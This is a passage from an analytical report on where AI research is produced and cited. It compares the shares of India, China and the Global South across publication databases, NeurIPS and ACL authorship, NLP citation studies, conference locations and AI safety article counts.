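Unknown affiliations also distort comparisons over time. Stanford HAI attributes the jump in them to changes in the database's records. The previous edition gave India 9.2% for 2023, according to D'Monte (2025), in *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study*. India's share has since fallen, but over the same year China's fell proportionally more, from 23.2% to 17.8%, as did Europe's, from 15.2% to 11.1%, so India probably gained on both.

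Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares (2026), in *Connected, but on whose terms?*, studied international co-authorship across 185 countries and five research fields from 2015 to 2024. India "rose sharply", Saudi Arabia joined the leading group, and Singapore became a gateway for Southeast Asia. They conclude that more countries now take part but that new centres often concentrate activity within their own regions. Their abstract has no country shares. Hung's figures for nearly the same years show India's share rising by only 1.6 percentage points. Much of the sharp rise may therefore be growth in the volume of AI research everywhere.

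| Source | Data and period | Counting rule | India | Iran and Brazil | Africa and Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draux | Dimensions, 2012–2023 | Not stated | Over 17,000 papers in 2023 | 10,000 to 140,000 papers each | Africa, South America and most Asian countries: under 5% together |
| ETO | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | Full | 10% | Each under about 2% | Each country under about 2% |
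| Hung | OpenAlex, 2025 | Fractional, by author | 9.8% | Within the remaining 18.5% | Within the remaining 18.5% |
| Stanford HAI | OpenAlex, English only, 2024 | Full | 7.6% | Iran at most 4.3%, Brazil at most 1.2% | Sub-Saharan Africa 0.8%, Latin America and Caribbean 1.2% |
| Steinert and colleagues | Co-authored papers, 2015–2024 | Not stated | "Rose sharply" | No figure | No figure |

The upper limits for Iran and Brazil in the Stanford row are the totals for their World Bank regions. South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa together have about 23% of the credits with a known country, or about 52% with China. At NeurIPS 2025, the Global South had 4.4% of first authors without China and 41.8% with it. The comparison is rough because the World Bank's Middle East includes Israel and the four regions omit Southeast Asia. But Singapore accounts for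 most of the 4.4%, so a closer match would widen the gap between the two sources.

### India in the databases and at the conferences

Comparing India with China avoids most of the problem of unknown affiliations, provided that databases are missing Indian and Chinese addresses at similar rates. The table gives the number of Indian papers for every 100 Chinese ones. It also includes a press report, Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research*, on a study by Change Engine, an Indian AI accelerator, of ten leading conferences.

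| Count | India | China | Indian papers per 100 Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI publications in English, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 7.6% | 17.8% | 43 |
| All AI articles, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 10% | 25% | 41 |
| All AI papers, 2025 (Hung) | 9.8% | 35.9% | 27 |
| Most-cited articles, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 6% | 33% | 19 |
| Ten leading conferences, 2018–2023 (Outlook Business) | 1.4% | 22.8% | 6 |
| First authors at NeurIPS 2025 (The Economist) | 0.5% | 37.4% | 1.3 |

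India's share of all AI papers in 2025 was at least ten times its share at NeurIPS, which cannot have exceeded the 1.0% of resolved credit that went to all lower-middle-income countries combined. The counting rule does not explain the gap, because Hung and Bakhtiarifard et al. both count fractionally.

Venue selection is part of the explanation. Journals and smaller conferences publish much work that NeurIPS would reject, and Indian articles average 11.4 citations, compared with 22.3 for Chinese and 33.9 for American ones. ETO defines the most-cited articles as the top tenth of each year's publications. If NeurIPS papers were a random draw from that tenth, India would have about 6% of them, but it has only 0.5% of first authors. Selection by citations therefore reduces India's share by about 40%, and going from that tenth to NeurIPS reduces it about twelvefold. NeurIPS is more selective than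 a top tenth, which would account for some of this, and citation counts have the weaknesses MacroPolo pointed out. Still, the quality of the papers seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Broader databases also cover a different mix of topics. ETO's *The state of global AI research* classifies 32% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 as computer vision, 15% as robotics and 11% as language processing. All three fields have their own large conferences, and NeurIPS publishes only some of their work. Databases include applied papers that a general machine learning conference would rarely accept, such as one that uses a standard image classifier to detect crop disease.

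A narrow subject definition doesn't exclude applied papers, because they can easily carry a machine learning tag. Hung's data include computer vision and language papers only if OpenAlex also tags them as AI or machine learning, and India's share is still 9.8%. The databases don't separate new methods from applications of old ones, so we can't tell from these counts how much of India's output is the sort of work that NeurIPS publishes.

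### What the databases leave out

Language is the most obvious filter. Stanford HAI counts only English publications, and ETO requires an English title or abstract, which excludes articles published solely in Chinese. Lenders and Oloo also limited their review of fairness research to English sources. These filters probably exclude a larger share of research from Brazil, Iran and Francophone Africa than from India, Kenya or Nigeria, where universities work largely in English. They may account for some of India's lead over Brazil.

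The biologist Tatsuya Amano and his team found that, across the sciences, non-native English speakers and researchers from low-income countries publish fewer papers in English than native speakers from rich countries, according to The Scientist's *How English-Centric Metrics Distort Global Scientific Productivity*. Nobody has shown how far this holds in AI, where even researchers in Beijing and São Paulo usually want their papers read in English.

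Regional journals are another gap. Scopus and Web of Science developed around subscription journals, so *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024) tests their coverage, and OpenAlex's, against ROAD, a catalogue of 62,701 open-access journals. The gap matters most for "diamond" journals, which charge neither readers nor authors. *How the Global South is reshaping scholarly communication* credits the Global South with pioneering these journals and highlights Latin America's leadership in non-commercial publishing.

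*The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) finds that OpenAlex covers diamond journals better than Scopus and Web of Science do, and that these journals mostly serve local authors and readers. But high-income countries have the largest share of authorship even in diamond journals, except in the social sciences and humanities. Adding the missing journals would therefore raise Latin American and African totals more in AI policy or ethics than in machine learning.

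Workshops are harder to trace. The counts of accepted papers described earlier exclude them, and NeurIPS (2025) lists 63 at that year's conference, eight of them in Mexico City. A workshop paper enters OpenAlex if its authors post it as a preprint, but a talk at a regional meeting without published proceedings leaves nothing to count. Lenders and Oloo dropped workshop abstracts when they could not get the full paper.

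Papers with no country assigned are the largest gap by far. OpenAlex takes the country from the affiliation on the paper or infers it from the author's recent publications. Stanford HAI lists a limited publication record among the reasons a paper's country can't be determined. This particularly affects countries where many authors are publishing for the first time.

Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.3% of the credits with a known region, but 37.3% of all credits have no known region. By the formula used earlier for NeurIPS, the region's true share would be 1.8% if its credits were twice as common among the unknowns as among the rest, and 3.3% if they were five times as common. Even 3.3% would be well below the region's share of the world's population, which is about 15%.

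### Researchers, submissions and acceptances

A country can have few conference papers because it has few researchers, because its researchers seldom submit, or because reviewers seldom accept what they send. If N is the number of researchers, s the average number of papers each submits and a the share that reviewers accept, then

accepted papers = N × s × a.

Conference counts give only the product of N, s and a. A scholarship programme would raise N, money for computing might raise s, and changes to reviewing would raise a, so anyone who wants to act on the counts needs to know which factor is low.

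India's low number of NeurIPS first authors does not seem to be due to a shortage of AI researchers. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Zeki, reports 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India in 2025 and 6,610 in Singapore. Only 18.5% of those in India hold doctorates, compared with 36% in Singapore, but India still has nearly four times as many doctorate holders in this group. At NeurIPS that year, Singapore had 157 first authors and India had 28. Brazil had three, despite having 11,100 people on Zeki's list. Zeki also reports fewer AI authors and inventors in Japan and South Korea than in Singapore, which is hard to believe, so its figures support only a rough comparison. The published list includes no African country.

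A low acceptance rate cannot explain most of India's gap either. If India had submitted 10% of the 21,575 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025, in line with its share of all AI articles, its 28 accepted papers would mean an acceptance rate of 1.3%, compared with the usual rate of about 25%. Even if reviewers had accepted Indian papers at only half the usual rate, India would have submitted about 230 papers, or 1% of the total. Most of the gap must therefore arise before review, because Indian researchers send their work elsewhere, work on other topics or don't try.

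The same reasoning fails for Africa. Its two first authors could result from eight submissions at the usual acceptance rate or 40 at a fifth of that rate. A shortage of researchers is more plausible there than in India, since Africa has few papers in the broad databases too. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) looked for AI in 77 million works from every science, published between 2002 and 2024, and assigned each to its first author's country. In the physical sciences and engineering, high rates of AI use per head of population have spread to virtually every region except sub-Saharan Africa. But these are counts of papers, so a university with many capable researchers who lack the time or money to publish would look the same as one with few researchers.

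Conferences rarely publish submissions by country. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) reports that its 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 main-track submissions, about 20,000 (69%) of them from China. That share is much higher than China's 37% of first authors at NeurIPS, either because Chinese researchers favour AAAI or because reviewers reject more of their papers. Telling which is true would require submission and acceptance data from the same conference.

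ICLR makes rejected papers public, so researchers can compare them with accepted ones. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, used its submissions from 2017 to 2020 and found that women received lower scores and had fewer papers accepted than men. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) extends the period to 2022 and matches papers on features such as year and topic before comparing acceptance rates, so that a difference in topic is not mistaken for a difference in treatment. Researchers could apply the same design to authors' countries. According to Paper Copilot, the visible rejections may be only some of the total at conferences where authors choose whether to release a rejected paper.

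One reason to expect a difference is that *Global North-South science inequalities due to language and funding barriers* (2026) reports higher rejection rates for non-native English speakers across the sciences. China's record shows that language does not prevent a country from succeeding at machine learning conferences, though it may still put individual authors at a disadvantage.

Small samples would limit an ICLR study of lower-income countries. If researchers there submitted 40 papers in a year and reviewers accepted 30%, chance alone could move the acceptance rate by about 14 percentage points either way. Pooling four such years would halve the margin to about seven points. That would be enough to detect a large disparity for lower-income countries as a group, but not for Kenya or Bangladesh alone.

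## Who publishes and who is cited in language-processing research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build programs that handle human language, such as translation systems and chatbots. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps most of their conference papers in one open archive, the ACL Anthology. Having these papers in one place, with their authors' workplaces listed, makes NLP easier to study than machine learning as a whole. The most detailed comparison of countries by both papers and citations comes from this field.

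Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, started from the 71,568 papers that the Anthology held in January 2022. The Anthology's catalogue does not list affiliations, so they extracted the text of each PDF and searched the header for a country, or for one of about 18,000 universities whose country they knew. They found one country for 48,815 papers, several for 7,062 and none for 14,818. These counts add up to about 900 fewer than the total, probably because the team dropped prefaces, programmes and other non-research items.

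To test the method, they checked the program's results against their own reading of 1,000 randomly chosen papers. The countries matched exactly for 845. In most of the other 155, the program had missed one of several countries or found none. The program found no country for 21% of all papers, so a random 1,000 should include about 210 of these. So in at least 55 of the 845 matches, neither the program nor the human reader found a country. Among papers that the program assigned a country, its accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

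Rungta and colleagues argue that these errors do not favour particular countries, because their list of universities is exhaustive and the failures come from page layouts, which differ between venues. But some venues draw most of their papers from one country. The Anthology includes local conferences such as ROCLING in Taiwan and TALN in France. *Using NLP to quantify the environmental cost and diversity benefits* (Przybyła and Shardlow, 2022) lists these separately from international conferences. A layout that the program cannot read may therefore remove many papers from the same country.

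### Where the authors work

Authors in North America and Western Europe wrote 65% of the papers, and authors in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia together wrote 3.7%. Rungta and colleagues use full counting. The percentages must be shares of the papers with a known country, because shares of all papers would leave only about a tenth for China, Japan, India and everywhere else.

By the formula used earlier for NeurIPS, the 3.7% would rise to 4.5% if papers from those three regions were twice as common among the unresolved fifth of papers as among the rest, and to 6.8% if they were five times as common.

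The 3.7% includes Singapore but leaves out much of the Global South. Rungta and colleagues place Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean in North America, and India, Iran and Vietnam in the same region as China and Japan. The published shares therefore cannot be used to calculate a Global South total, with or without China. The regional lists also count papers that write "Russia" under Central Asia and papers that write "Russian Federation" under Eastern Europe, so the moderate gains in citations reported for Central Asia since 2013 may come largely from Russian papers.

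Many countries with few papers have many languages. Rungta and colleagues list 710 for Indonesia, 524 for Nigeria, 453 for India and 228 for Brazil. A shortage of local researchers hinders NLP more directly than most of machine learning, because building and checking a system for a language takes people who speak it. Masakhane, a grassroots organisation that promotes NLP research on African languages by Africans, tries to fill part of this gap.

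Przybyła and Shardlow made a separate count of 60,572 Anthology papers from 1965 to 2020, using only the first author's location. When a paper gave no address, they used the most common location among other papers with the same e-mail domain. This left 0.8% of locations unknown, so most gaps in affiliation data seem fixable with some extra work. First authors came from 135 countries, but the United States, China and Germany supplied half the papers.

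They measure how evenly the papers are spread using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For n amounts x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

G is 0 if all the amounts are equal and close to 1 if one country has nearly everything. Przybyła and Shardlow define diversity as 1 − G, which is 0.11 for countries over the whole period. The yearly value rose until about 2013 and then fell, and in 2020 it was the lowest since 2008. Przybyła and Shardlow do not explain the fall. China's growth is an obvious possible cause, since a rising share for one very large producer makes the distribution more unequal. Diversity on this measure may also fall when more countries publish, because a country that enters with a single paper increases the inequality among those counted.

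### Collaboration between regions

Rungta and colleagues also counted papers with authors in more than one country. North America had 2,003 joint papers with Europe and 1,525 with Asia. Africa and South America had very few joint papers with any other region, and they worked more with Asia and Europe than with North America.

They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly each region spreads its joint papers over its partners. Between 2000 and 2021 the coefficient rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Africa and from 0.41 to 0.61 for South America. They describe this as decreased collaboration, but a higher coefficient means that joint papers are spread less evenly, not that there are fewer of them. For example, if African researchers had 2, 2 and 1 joint papers with three other regions, the coefficient would be 0.13. If they had 40, 20 and 10 twenty years later, it would more than double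 to 0.29, although the number of joint papers would be 14 times as high.

The starting values are also surprisingly low. If a region has joint papers with only m of ten regions, its coefficient cannot be lower than 1 − m/10. A value of 0.37 would therefore require African authors to have had joint papers with at least seven regions by 2000, which is a lot for a continent with so few papers. Rungta and colleagues may have left out the regions with no joint papers. If so, a first paper with a new partner region would tend to raise the coefficient, even though collaboration had widened. The small number of joint papers is good evidence that African and South American researchers have few partners abroad, but the trend in the coefficient is not evidence that they are losing partners.

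### How the study measures citations

Rungta and colleagues took their citation data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and kept only citations from one Anthology paper to another. A citation in a NeurIPS paper or a linguistics journal therefore counts for nothing. For country j and year k, the mean number of citations per paper is

MC(j, k) = Σᵢ Cₖ(i) · 1(i ∈ j) / Σᵢ 1(i ∈ j).

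Both sums run over all papers published up to year k. Cₖ(i) is the number of citations paper i had received by then, and 1(i ∈ j) is 1 if the paper belongs to country j and 0 otherwise.

The study calculated this only for the ten countries with the most papers: the United States, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, India, Canada, Spain and Italy. China and India are the only Global South countries among them. The study therefore contains no evidence on whether other researchers cite papers from Kenya or Brazil less than comparable papers from Europe.

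The gap in mean citations across the ten countries grew from 6.31 in 2000 to 15.11 in 2021. The United States was well ahead throughout, followed by the United Kingdom and Canada, and growth in China and Germany sped up in the last eight years. The wider gap does not show that the countries have become more unequal in relative terms, because the field now has many more papers and therefore many more citations. If every country's mean had risen 2.4-fold, the gap would have grown by the same factor and the ratios between countries would not have changed.

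Citation inequality has also risen outside NLP. Rungta and colleagues cite an earlier study of several sciences, in which the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of authors rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015.

The gap between typical papers is much smaller. In 2021 the median American paper had six citations and the median Indian paper had three. A few very highly cited papers raise the American mean, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have more of these than the other countries. The mean shows whose work shaped the field, while the median is a better guide to what an ordinary author can expect.

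Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so Rungta and colleagues also compared papers of the same age. The gap between the most and least cited of the ten countries was about 3.5 citations one to two years after publication and about 23 after 15 years. They conclude that the influence of Indian and Spanish papers is surprisingly short-lived. However, only papers published by 2006 had reached the age of 15 by 2021, so the 15-year figure is little evidence about later Indian papers.

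### Who cites whom

The second measure is the citation fraction, the share of country k's references that go to papers from country j:

F(k, j) = Σᵢ Σᵣ 1(i ∈ k) · 1(r ∈ j) / Σᵢ |R(i)| · 1(i ∈ k).

Here r runs over R(i), the references in paper i, and |R(i)| is their number. Rungta and colleagues describe F as the average over a country's papers, but the formula pools all the references, so papers with long reference lists carry more weight.

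Each of the ten countries cites its own papers more than those of any other country. American papers come next, with about 18.5% of references, followed by British (10.9%), German (9.5%) and Canadian papers (6.3%). If authors picked their references at random, a country that wrote a fifth of the papers would receive about a fifth of the references. Rungta and colleagues do not compare these percentages with each country's share of papers, so we cannot tell from them which countries are cited more than chance would predict.

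They also infer that about 29% of the ten countries' references go to the rest of the world, since about 71% go to the ten countries themselves. But a fifth of Anthology papers have no known country. Unless authors cite those papers unusually rarely, most of the 29% goes to papers of unknown origin, and the rest of the world's share is much smaller.

References have become more evenly spread among the ten countries, with the average Gini coefficient falling from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021. Rungta and colleagues calculate that it would reach zero in about 39 years at this rate, though zero is an odd target because it would mean that authors cite Spain as often as the United States however much each publishes. The trend is still encouraging. But the gap in mean citations has widened, so the claim in the paper's abstract that disparities are still increasing holds for only one of its two citation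 measures.

### What the controls for venue and topic establish

Chinese or Indian papers might receive fewer citations simply because more of them appear at minor venues or on unpopular topics. To check, Rungta and colleagues compared the median citation count of each country's papers with the overall median at each of 13 venues. They did the same for ten topics, which they identified from common word pairs in titles, such as "sentiment analysis".

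| Country | Venues where its median is above the venue's (of 13) | Topics where its median is above the topic's (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 6 | Not stated |
| Japan | At most 1 | 3 |
| China | 0 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 1 |

On three topics where the United States and China published similar numbers of papers, the median Chinese paper received 57% to 71% as many citations as the median American one. In sentiment analysis, 82 American papers had a median of 7 citations and 65 Chinese papers a median of 4. The medians were 10.5 and 7.5 in dependency parsing, the analysis of grammatical structure, and 10 and 6 in relation extraction, which finds connections between the people and things named in a text.

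Neither venue nor topic alone explains the citation gap. But the checks controlled for these factors separately, and neither controlled for publication year. China's output grew late, so the average Chinese paper at ACL is probably newer than the average American one and has had less time to collect citations. Comparing papers from the same venue, year and topic would show how much of the gap is due to age, and the team's public dataset contains the data needed to do this.

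Quality is harder to control for. Rungta and colleagues assume that papers at the same venue are roughly equally good, but acceptance only sets a minimum. American papers could exceed that minimum by more on average, which would make the citation gap partly deserved. But reviewers could also demand more of authors from India or China, in which case the accepted papers from those countries would be better than the rest and the gap would understate how badly they are treated.

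Language may also affect who is cited. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compares the most and least cited tenths of NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. The highly cited papers were easier to read on 12 of 15 measures, although the differences were small. This could put authors writing in a second language at a slight disadvantage, but the comparison is not by country.

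The Anthology includes TALN's papers, which are mostly in French, although Rungta and colleagues describe it as always in English. Few researchers outside the French-speaking world can read these papers, which presumably lowers France's mean citation count.

The study also counts national self-citations, without separating citations to a researcher's own earlier papers from citations to colleagues in the same country. Both kinds raise the totals of a country with a large research community, because it has more researchers who can cite its papers.

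### Prestige and preprints

Readers may also cite a paper because they trust its authors' institution. In *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?*, Nishioka, Färber and Saier (2022) held the paper constant by matching 36,628 preprints on bioRxiv, a biology server, with their journal versions. They reason that readers of a preprint have no peer review to rely on and so give more weight to where the authors work. In support, they cite a survey in which 35% of researchers considered the author's institution very or extremely important in judging a preprint's credibility.

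Nishioka and colleagues counted citations over the 24 months after each preprint appeared and calculated Gini coefficients across institutions and countries. Across countries, the coefficient was 0.18 for preprints and 0.10 for journal versions. Across institutions, it was 0.23 and 0.12. They conclude that affiliation affects citations and that peer review reduces the effect.

Part of the difference may be noise. Preprints receive fewer citations, and small counts vary more by chance, which raises a Gini coefficient even without bias. Among papers that later appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE*, 82% of preprints had no citations, compared with 17% of the journal versions. Nishioka and colleagues grouped papers by the time between preprint and publication and nearly always found a higher coefficient for preprints. But the gap shrank when preprints had been out longer before publication, which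 noise would also produce.

The countries that rank higher for preprints than for journal versions are a mix of rich and poor, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya, Uganda, Ethiopia and Tanzania. Those that rank lower are also mixed, and include Bangladesh, Nigeria, Vietnam, Japan and Switzerland. Prestige probably affects citations, but these data do not show that it works against lower-income countries as a group. The main analysis leaves out countries with fewer than ten articles, so it misses the smallest research communities.

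### Separate citation networks

In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) examined whether American and Chinese researchers at NeurIPS cite each other. They combined reference lists from the 9,460 NeurIPS papers of 2012 to 2021 with institutional records from AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers. They dropped 4,038 papers whose authors were not in AMiner, then papers from multinational companies, from outside the three regions they compared, and from more than one region. That left 1,792 papers, or 19%.

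| Origin of the paper | Share of the 1,792 papers | Share of Chinese papers' citations | Share of American papers' citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34% | 21% | 9% |
| United States | 60% | 34% | 41% |

Zhao and colleagues compare the citation shares with the shares of papers in the dataset and conclude that each side neglects the other. This is a poor baseline, because the references include older work and papers from outside NeurIPS. By the same test, Chinese researchers neglect Chinese papers, which make up 34% of the dataset but only 21% of their citations. The dataset also overrepresents Chinese papers, which were 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a Chinese database probably inflates China's share of the dataset.

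Comparing the two groups of citing authors avoids much of this problem. Chinese papers make up 2.3 times as large a share of Chinese authors' citations as of American authors', while American papers make up only 1.2 times as large a share of American authors' citations as of Chinese authors'. Chinese researchers therefore cite American work nearly as much as Americans do, but Americans cite Chinese work much less than Chinese researchers do. Differences in topic may account for some of this. Zhao and colleagues mention tracking people across video frames, an active subject in China that many North American researchers avoid because of concerns about surveillance. Excluding joint papers probably also exaggerates the split, since their authors are the most likely to know both literatures.

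Because of the split, a highly cited paper may be little known in other regions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of PCANet, an image classification method from a laboratory in Singapore. It has about 1,200 citations, largely from Chinese and other East Asian institutions, and many researchers in Europe or North America may never have come across it. Researchers synthesizing evidence could miss such work if they find papers by following references in the ones they already know.

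However, *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) analysed more than 45 million publications from all of science between 1980 and 2025 and found that Chinese researchers do not favour domestic work significantly more than researchers in other major countries do. This is compatible with the NeurIPS figures, in which Chinese authors were less inclined than American ones to cite work from their own country.

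*Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025) maps citations between countries in computer science as a network, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. China and India gained most as bridges between other countries, but only 3 of 25 countries at the edge of the network moved closer to its centre. The tendency to cite within one's own region more than doubled, from 0.028 to 0.074, but remained weak on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means that all citations stay within the region.

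### Authors at ACL since 2024

Rungta and colleagues' data end at the beginning of 2022, and country counts for later conferences are scarce. *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a post on a forum about peer review, lists the leading countries at ACL, the association's annual conference.

| Country | First authors, ACL 2024 | First authors, ACL 2025 | All authors, ACL 2025 |
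|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30.5% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| United States | 29.5% | 14.0% | 18.6% |
| India | 3.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| South Korea | Not listed | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Germany | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 4.5% | Not listed | 2.9% |
| Singapore | Not listed | Not listed | 2.4% |

The post lists 12 countries that together account for 90% of all authors in 2025. Of these, only China, Singapore and India are in the Global South by UNCTAD's definition. Together they account for 55.7%, or 4.7% without China. The remaining 10% covers every other country, including all of Africa and Latin America, so the Global South's share without China is between 4.7% and 14.7%.

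The change between the two years is too large to accept at face value. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 1,915 accepted papers from about 4,835 submissions for the 2024 conference, including those in Findings, a companion volume. Paper Copilot's *ACL 2025 Venue Overview* lists 3,091 accepted papers from 8,360 submissions for 2025. If the shares in the post describe accepted papers, the number of American first authors fell from about 565 to 433 while the number of accepted papers grew by 61%. If they describe submissions, the number of American first authors fell from about 1,430 to 1,170, which is no easier to explain.

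It is more likely that the figures cover different things, perhaps accepted papers in 2024 and submissions in 2025. The 2025 list also gives the number of authors who "submitted" ten or more papers, which supports this explanation. China is almost certainly the largest contributor to ACL now, but the size of its lead among accepted papers is unclear.

India's share is more informative, because it is similar in both years. Indian institutions had 4.6% of first authors at ACL 2025 and 0.5% at NeurIPS 2025. If the ACL figure describes accepted papers, it corresponds to about 140 first authors, compared with 28 at NeurIPS. This supports the earlier conclusion that India's share at NeurIPS is small in large part because its researchers send their work elsewhere. India's share of first authors is twice its share of all authors, so its researchers do not appear mainly as junior partners on foreign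 projects.

Official statistics show little about Global South participation. Tint (2025), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of ‘Diversity’*, reports that the latest public membership figures from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) date from 2017 and use only three regions. The Americas had 55% of members, Europe, Africa and the Middle East had 19%, and Asia and Oceania had 23%. This puts Brazil in the same group as the United States, and Kenya in the same group as Germany. Paper Copilot has no country data for the ACL 2025 conference either. Comparable counts for EMNLP, the field's other large conference, or for ACL 2026 do not seem to be public.

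Tint searched the Anthology for 15 keywords, took the 50 most relevant authors for each, and looked up the continent where each of the 750 people works. Only two work in Africa, one on speech recognition and the other on bias, and none works in South America. For the 12 keywords that were technical topics, 26.5% of the authors work in Asia. For the other three, "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", 10% work in Asia and 48% in North America.

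Tint argues that diversity in NLP is concentrated in fairness research. His figures support this for women, but for geography they mostly show the reverse, because fairness research has a smaller Asian share, which outweighs its one African and three Oceanian researchers. His sample consists of the researchers a search engine ranked highest, so it represents prominent people rather than the whole field. But if the pattern is real, databases that count fairness as AI safety research will tend to show a smaller Asian share than others.

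### Where the conferences meet

Conference organisers can choose a location more easily than they can change who has research funding. Przybyła and Shardlow tested whether location affects participation. They compared the distance between each first author's institution and the conference with the distance expected if authors chose conferences at random. Authors made many more short trips than expected, particularly of a few hundred kilometres, and far fewer trips of around 10,000 km.

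The preference for nearby conferences was strongest in countries with relatively low incomes, such as Serbia, the Philippines and Bulgaria, though the World Bank classifies none of these as low-income. Authors in the wealthy countries of the Middle East travelled furthest. The comparison leaves out countries with fewer than 15 papers, which probably excludes much of Africa.

We would expect these results if travel costs keep people away, but they have another possible explanation. The random comparison includes local conferences such as TALN and ROCLING, which exist to serve one country's researchers. A French author who publishes at TALN makes a short trip, but we can't infer from this whether moving ACL to Nairobi would bring in more Kenyan authors. Przybyła and Shardlow acknowledge that they cannot know who would have taken part if an event had been held elsewhere.

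Przybyła and Shardlow's comparison of individual conferences suggests that a distant location alone does not make authorship more diverse. LREC, a language-resources conference usually held around the Mediterranean, had by far the most diverse first authors for the distances they travelled. ACL's meetings in Sydney in 2006, Singapore in 2009 and Melbourne in 2018 involved very long journeys without a matching gain in diversity. Przybyła and Shardlow conclude that a new location helps only if organisers advertise the event in the region and researchers there attend. They could not estimate the effect for Africa, because the Anthology listed no events there up to 2019.

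A cleaner test would follow one conference as it moves and check whether authors from nearby countries become more common. ACL met in Bangkok in 2024 and in Vienna in 2025, and in the forum figures both China's and India's shares of first authors rose after the move to Europe. A strong location effect would have produced the opposite, but the figures are too unreliable to rule one out. The 2025 conference was also hybrid, according to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), so authors could present without travelling.

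Remote access may matter more than location for people who cannot afford to travel. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *Environmental conferences' formats should reflect values* (2025) reports that online meetings during the pandemic let more scholars from developing regions take part in environmental research conferences. Attending a conference is different from having a paper accepted, however, and Przybyła and Shardlow found that journals, which require no travel, had less diverse authors than many in-person events. They excluded the online conferences of 2020 and 2021 from the comparison because many authors had submitted before knowing the format.

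This year ACL met in San Diego, again with a remote option. According to ACL's *Conference Venue* page, a US visa application costs about $185, which is not refunded if the visa is refused, and some nationalities pay a further fee. ACL comes to Asia every third year, but in those years the association's Asia-Pacific chapter skips the smaller regional conference it runs with a partner organisation, as the ACL reports for 2024 explain.

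## Who publishes AI safety, alignment and evaluation research

By ETO's count, India had 10% of all AI articles published between 2019 and 2024, and China had 25%. Among articles on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, India has 4% and China 12%. The safety figures come from ETO's online Research Almanac, which uses the same coverage and counting rule as for all AI articles.

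The Almanac has two tables of countries, one covering all safety articles and the other only the most-cited 10% of each year's articles. A toggle labelled "top-cited", described in ETO's *Documentation*, switches between them. The last column below divides each country's number of highly cited articles by its total.

| Country | All safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share | Articles in the most-cited tenth | Share of that tenth | Highly cited as % of the country's own articles |
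|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
| Singapore | At most 931 | Under 2% | 165 | 3% | At least 17.7% |

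ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a blog post about an earlier edition, gives an average of 28 citations per safety article, while all ten countries in the most-cited table average more than 130. The averages are compatible because that table covers only the top tenth of articles by citations. If those articles average about 200 citations, they contribute 20 of the 28 citations in the overall average. China's share also differs, at 12% in one table and 16% in the other. Mistaking the most-cited table for the full count would put India at 100 safety articles instead of 2,327.

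India is the only lower-income country in the top ten of either table. Its safety articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones. Part of this gap is due to age, because India's annual output grew almost 16-fold between 2019 and 2024 and most of its articles are recent. ETO removes most of the effect of age by picking the most-cited tenth separately for each year, but only 4.3% of India's articles are in that tenth. These 100 articles received more than half of all citations to Indian safety research, and the other 2,227 average about six.

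China and India together have about 16% of safety articles, and India alone has 4%. They are the only Global South countries in the top ten by number of safety articles, so the Global South's total share is higher, with or without China. No country outside the top ten has more articles than Japan, which has 931 (1.7%). Among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, the Global South countries listed are China, Singapore and India, which together have 21%, or 5% without China.

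### The falling American share

ETO has published three editions of this count. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers the first. The total for the latest edition is estimated from the published counts and percentages.

| Period | Safety articles | US share | China's share | US share of most-cited tenth | China's share of most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
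| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | About 55,500 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

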